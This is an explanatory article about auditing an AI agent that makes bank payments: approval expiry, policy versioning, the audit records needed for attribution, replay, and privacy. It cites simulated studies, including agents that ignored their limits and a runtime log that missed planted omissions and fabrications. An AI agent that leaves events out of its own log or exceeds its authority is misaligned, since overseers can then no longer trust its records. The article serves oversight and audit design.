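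An expiry time is a useful backstop, but it is hard to choose. *Approved Too Late* (2026) applied checks to actions in five simulated systems, then repeated the checks against conditions eight steps later. The verdict changed for 5.3% of actions in one system and 48.4% in another. A bank would have to set a separate expiry time for each kind of payment and still check the conditions directly.

### The payment step by step

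In the paper's timed example, the agent can't confirm one of the facts behind the payment, such as the supplier's account details. A fast check takes 2 units of time and 4 of staff effort, while asking for clarification takes 6 units of time and 1 of effort. Both fit within the 8-unit time limit. The agent should choose the fast check if the bank puts customers first, or clarification if it puts its own costs first.

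1. At time 0, the agent assesses the payment and chooses clarification.
2. At time 6, the clarification confirms the supplier's details.
3. At time 7, an employee renews the approval, because the evidence has changed.
4. At time 10, every condition holds and the bank commits the payment.

The bank may have decided to put its own costs first, or it may have decided to put customers first and someone reversed the priority when passing the rule to the agent. The agent followed its instructions in both cases, and a log containing only the amount, the time and the word "paid" would be identical. But in the second case, the customer waited four units longer than the bank intended.

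To tell the histories apart, a reviewer needs both the priority the bank authorised and the one the agent received. Without them, the bank might replace a model that followed its prompt exactly. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (Kurz, Magg et al., 2026) reports the same kind of error in simulated investment decisions. A mistranslated weighting reversed the priority between the client's and the manager's interests, which changed the choice in 4 of 32 distinct situations even though the system followed the weighting faithfully.

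Now suppose the bank replaces version 3 of its payment policy with version 4 at time 8. Version 3 required one approval for a payment this large, but version 4 requires two if the supplier is new. At time 10 the software finds that the mandate and the approval refer to version 3, so it holds the payment. The bank updates the mandate, and two employees approve the payment under version 4 at times 12 and 13. The software repeats all its checks and commits the payment at time 14. Nobody has to repeat the clarification unless its result has expired.

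Software that relied on a saved copy of version 3 would have paid at time 10 with only one approval. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), acting on a saved policy violated the current one in 50% of evaluations. The researchers changed the permissions deliberately, so 50% isn't a rate to expect in practice. Rereading the policy and checking its version prevented these violations but also held back some actions that the current policy allowed. Each held payment therefore needs a fresh decision. Kurz and colleagues assign each one a responsible employee, a deputy and deadlines, and never treat a missed deadline as approval.

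The order of the policy change and the commitment also matters. If the policy changes at time 10, the simulation applies the change first and stops the payment. If it changes at time 11, the commitment was valid, but the bank may not have dispatched the payment yet. The bank should decide in advance whether such payments need another check. The record should also show both when a change took effect and when someone entered it. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether the software failed to apply a new policy or someone entered the policy late and backdated it.

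### Results from the simulation

Kurz and colleagues compared software that checks current conditions with versions that take shortcuts.

| Test | With current checks | With a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 144 payment histories, 123 of which should end without a payment | No unauthorised payments | 23 unauthorised payments when the software reused earlier conditions |
| 624 orderings of two competing payments | All decisions correct | 188 wrong sequences when it reused earlier checks on money and reserves |
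| 576 combinations of losses and reserves | All decisions correct | 69 uncovered combinations accepted when it compared only totals |

When the simulated agent ignored the limits on its choices, it made 34 wrong assessments in the 144 histories, but the checks at commitment stopped every unauthorised payment. This is encouraging for banks that can't fully trust an agent's judgement. However, the checks also blocked three payments that should have gone through, so they don't make a poor agent useful.

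Correct checks can't protect the bank from later events. In 56 of the 624 orderings, the cap fell after the payments were committed, which left them above it.

The simulation used fixed rules and invented evidence, with no language model. The same team wrote the specification and the reference answers, so a mistake in the specification could have gone unnoticed. The tests also ended at commitment, so they didn't cover dispatch, lost confirmations or the work of real staff. In a survey with 15 responses about a held payment, the median rating was 90 out of 100 for usefulness but 72 for how easy staff would find it. All 15 asked for a fuller explanation of matters such as loss cover and deadlines.

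### The minimum record for attribution

Kurz and colleagues' outcome record links the request to the rules the bank authorised, the rules the agent applied, the evidence and alternatives at the time, and the reason for each decision at commitment. To attribute a changed outcome to the model, prompt, policy or runtime, the bank needs at least this:

| Part | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Supplier, any reseller, exact version, and settings such as effort |
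| Prompt | Version, fingerprint, and the full text the model received |
| Policy | The versions in force at assessment, approval and commitment, and the version the agent applied |
| Runtime | Software version, tool definitions, and any experiments switched on |
| Decision | The evidence, the available options and the agent's proposal |
| Approval | Who approved what, what they saw, when, and under which versions |
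| Commitment | The result of each check and the order of events |
| Effect | Dispatch, confirmation and final account entries, all under one request number |

Some of these fields come from other proposals. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) includes the approval prompt the person saw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) keeps the rejected options, because "selected tool A" alone is not enough to reassess the choice.

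One missing version number can make the rest much less useful. Here are two hypothetical records of the same request:

| Field | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 60 units, new supplier | 60 units, new supplier |
| Model | 2026-10-01 | 2026-10-01 |
| Prompt | Version 14 | Version 14 |
| Policy | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| Runtime | 5.2 | Not recorded |
| Agent's choice | Fast check | Clarification |

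If Thursday's runtime was 5.3, the update may have removed the customer-first rule from the text the model received. If it was still 5.2, the agent may have chosen differently by chance. The first explanation requires a repair and the second requires more test runs, but the records contain no evidence that favours either.

Even with the missing number, one changed outcome would only point to a possible cause. In the coding tests of *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), repeating a run with nothing changed altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the runtime also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. The bank would therefore have to run the request many times on each runtime and hold everything else fixed. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) sets the same condition for attributing a difference to one part of a runtime. If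 the prompt had changed along with the runtime, the bank would need to test all four combinations of old and new prompts and runtimes.

Kurz and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could recover five facts from each of 47 complete records. All 235 facts were recoverable, but deleting any one part of the records left all 47 incomplete. This result follows from where the researchers stored each fact and doesn't show that human reviewers would reach the right diagnosis.

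### Three claims about one payment

With a good record, the bank can examine three claims separately.

| Claim | Main evidence | A payment for which only this claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The act was authorised | Instruction, mandate and approval in force at commitment | The bank pays the right supplier after withdrawing the agent's authority |
| It was carried out as approved | Approved amount and account, compared with the payment sent | The approval names the supplier's main account, but the money goes to its other account |
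| The result deserved acceptance | Confirmed delivery, final account entries and a genuine debt | The supplier had already received the money for this invoice |

The evidence should come from the systems that grant permission and move money, as well as from the agent. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's policy. If the server's log for that hour is missing, nobody can tell whether it did. The paper recommends that auditors report such a case as undecidable and name the missing record.

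A tamper-proof log doesn't solve this problem, because an agent can leave an event out before anyone seals the log. Zhao and colleagues cite a test in which a sealed log kept by the agent's own runtime exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the runtime exposed all 28.

The third claim can remain unresolved for some time. If the payment network's confirmation gets lost, the bank has to keep its loss reserve in place until it knows whether the money arrived. Kurz and colleagues cite FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, where a bank that asks about a payment and learns that there is no match can resend it under the original message number. A new number could make the second attempt look like a separate payment.

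Published descriptions of agents cover this stage poorly. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 papers and other public documents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only two clearly described recovery and only one a way to contest an action. The sample isn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish.

### What replay can reproduce

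An investigator who reruns the agent to settle a dispute may not get the original result if the model is hosted by a supplier. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because suppliers process requests in batches of different sizes. A model running locally, one request at a time with a fixed random seed, did replay exactly.

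Replaying an agent's saved code can produce different results even without calling a model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the saved code from 71 failed agent runs in a set of simulated apps. Only 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

Most of the other 29 runs had differed only in messages about expired logins and ended with the right data. In four of the 29, the output and test results matched but the databases did not, so an investigator who compared only what the agent printed would have accepted them. In one run, resetting the generator had the side effect of giving several logins the same token, so logging out of one session would also end another.

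A replay tool can supply a model's stored answers instead of calling the model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested this in ten scenarios, and none needed a live model. But only two of ten jobs that used tools ran to the end, because the software had no stored tool responses to supply. In a second paper, also titled *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that a later version can supply them, but that version has not yet gone through the same evaluation.

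The bank can explain a payment without reproducing the model's output. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that preserving the inputs, the checks and the state that the organisation accepted is enough. For the 60-unit payment, an investigator can run the stored proposal, policy, approval and order of events through the commitment software, which should produce the same decision every time. If the same version of the model is still available, the investigator can then run it 20 times on the original input text to see whether its choice was typical.

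### Storage and privacy

Keeping this much text is affordable. If the bank's 40 agents together handle 20,000 cases a day, and each case takes ten model calls with 100 kilobytes of text per call, the bank would record 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7.3 terabytes a year. Much of the text repeats from one call to the next, so the bank can store each passage once and refer to it by its fingerprint.

Privacy is the harder problem, because the text contains account numbers, invoices and customers' messages. Keeping only fingerprints of the text would protect some of it, but an investigator could use them only to check that a text is unchanged, not to recover what the model read. A fingerprint of an account number may not hide the number, since someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

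*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it. Without that reasoning, it is harder to diagnose a fault like Claude Code's, which was caused by missing reasoning. Where its contract allows, a bank could keep the reasoning for a few weeks under restricted access. It could keep the version numbers and approvals for as long as customers can dispute a payment.

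Different people also need different parts of the record. An auditor needs the policy versions and permissions, while the supplier may need only the record of its own payment and a way to get a mistake corrected. When the bank removes something from a reviewer's copy, it should mark the gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends distinguishing between evidence an organisation has withheld and evidence it never captured, since a reviewer can request access only to withheld evidence.
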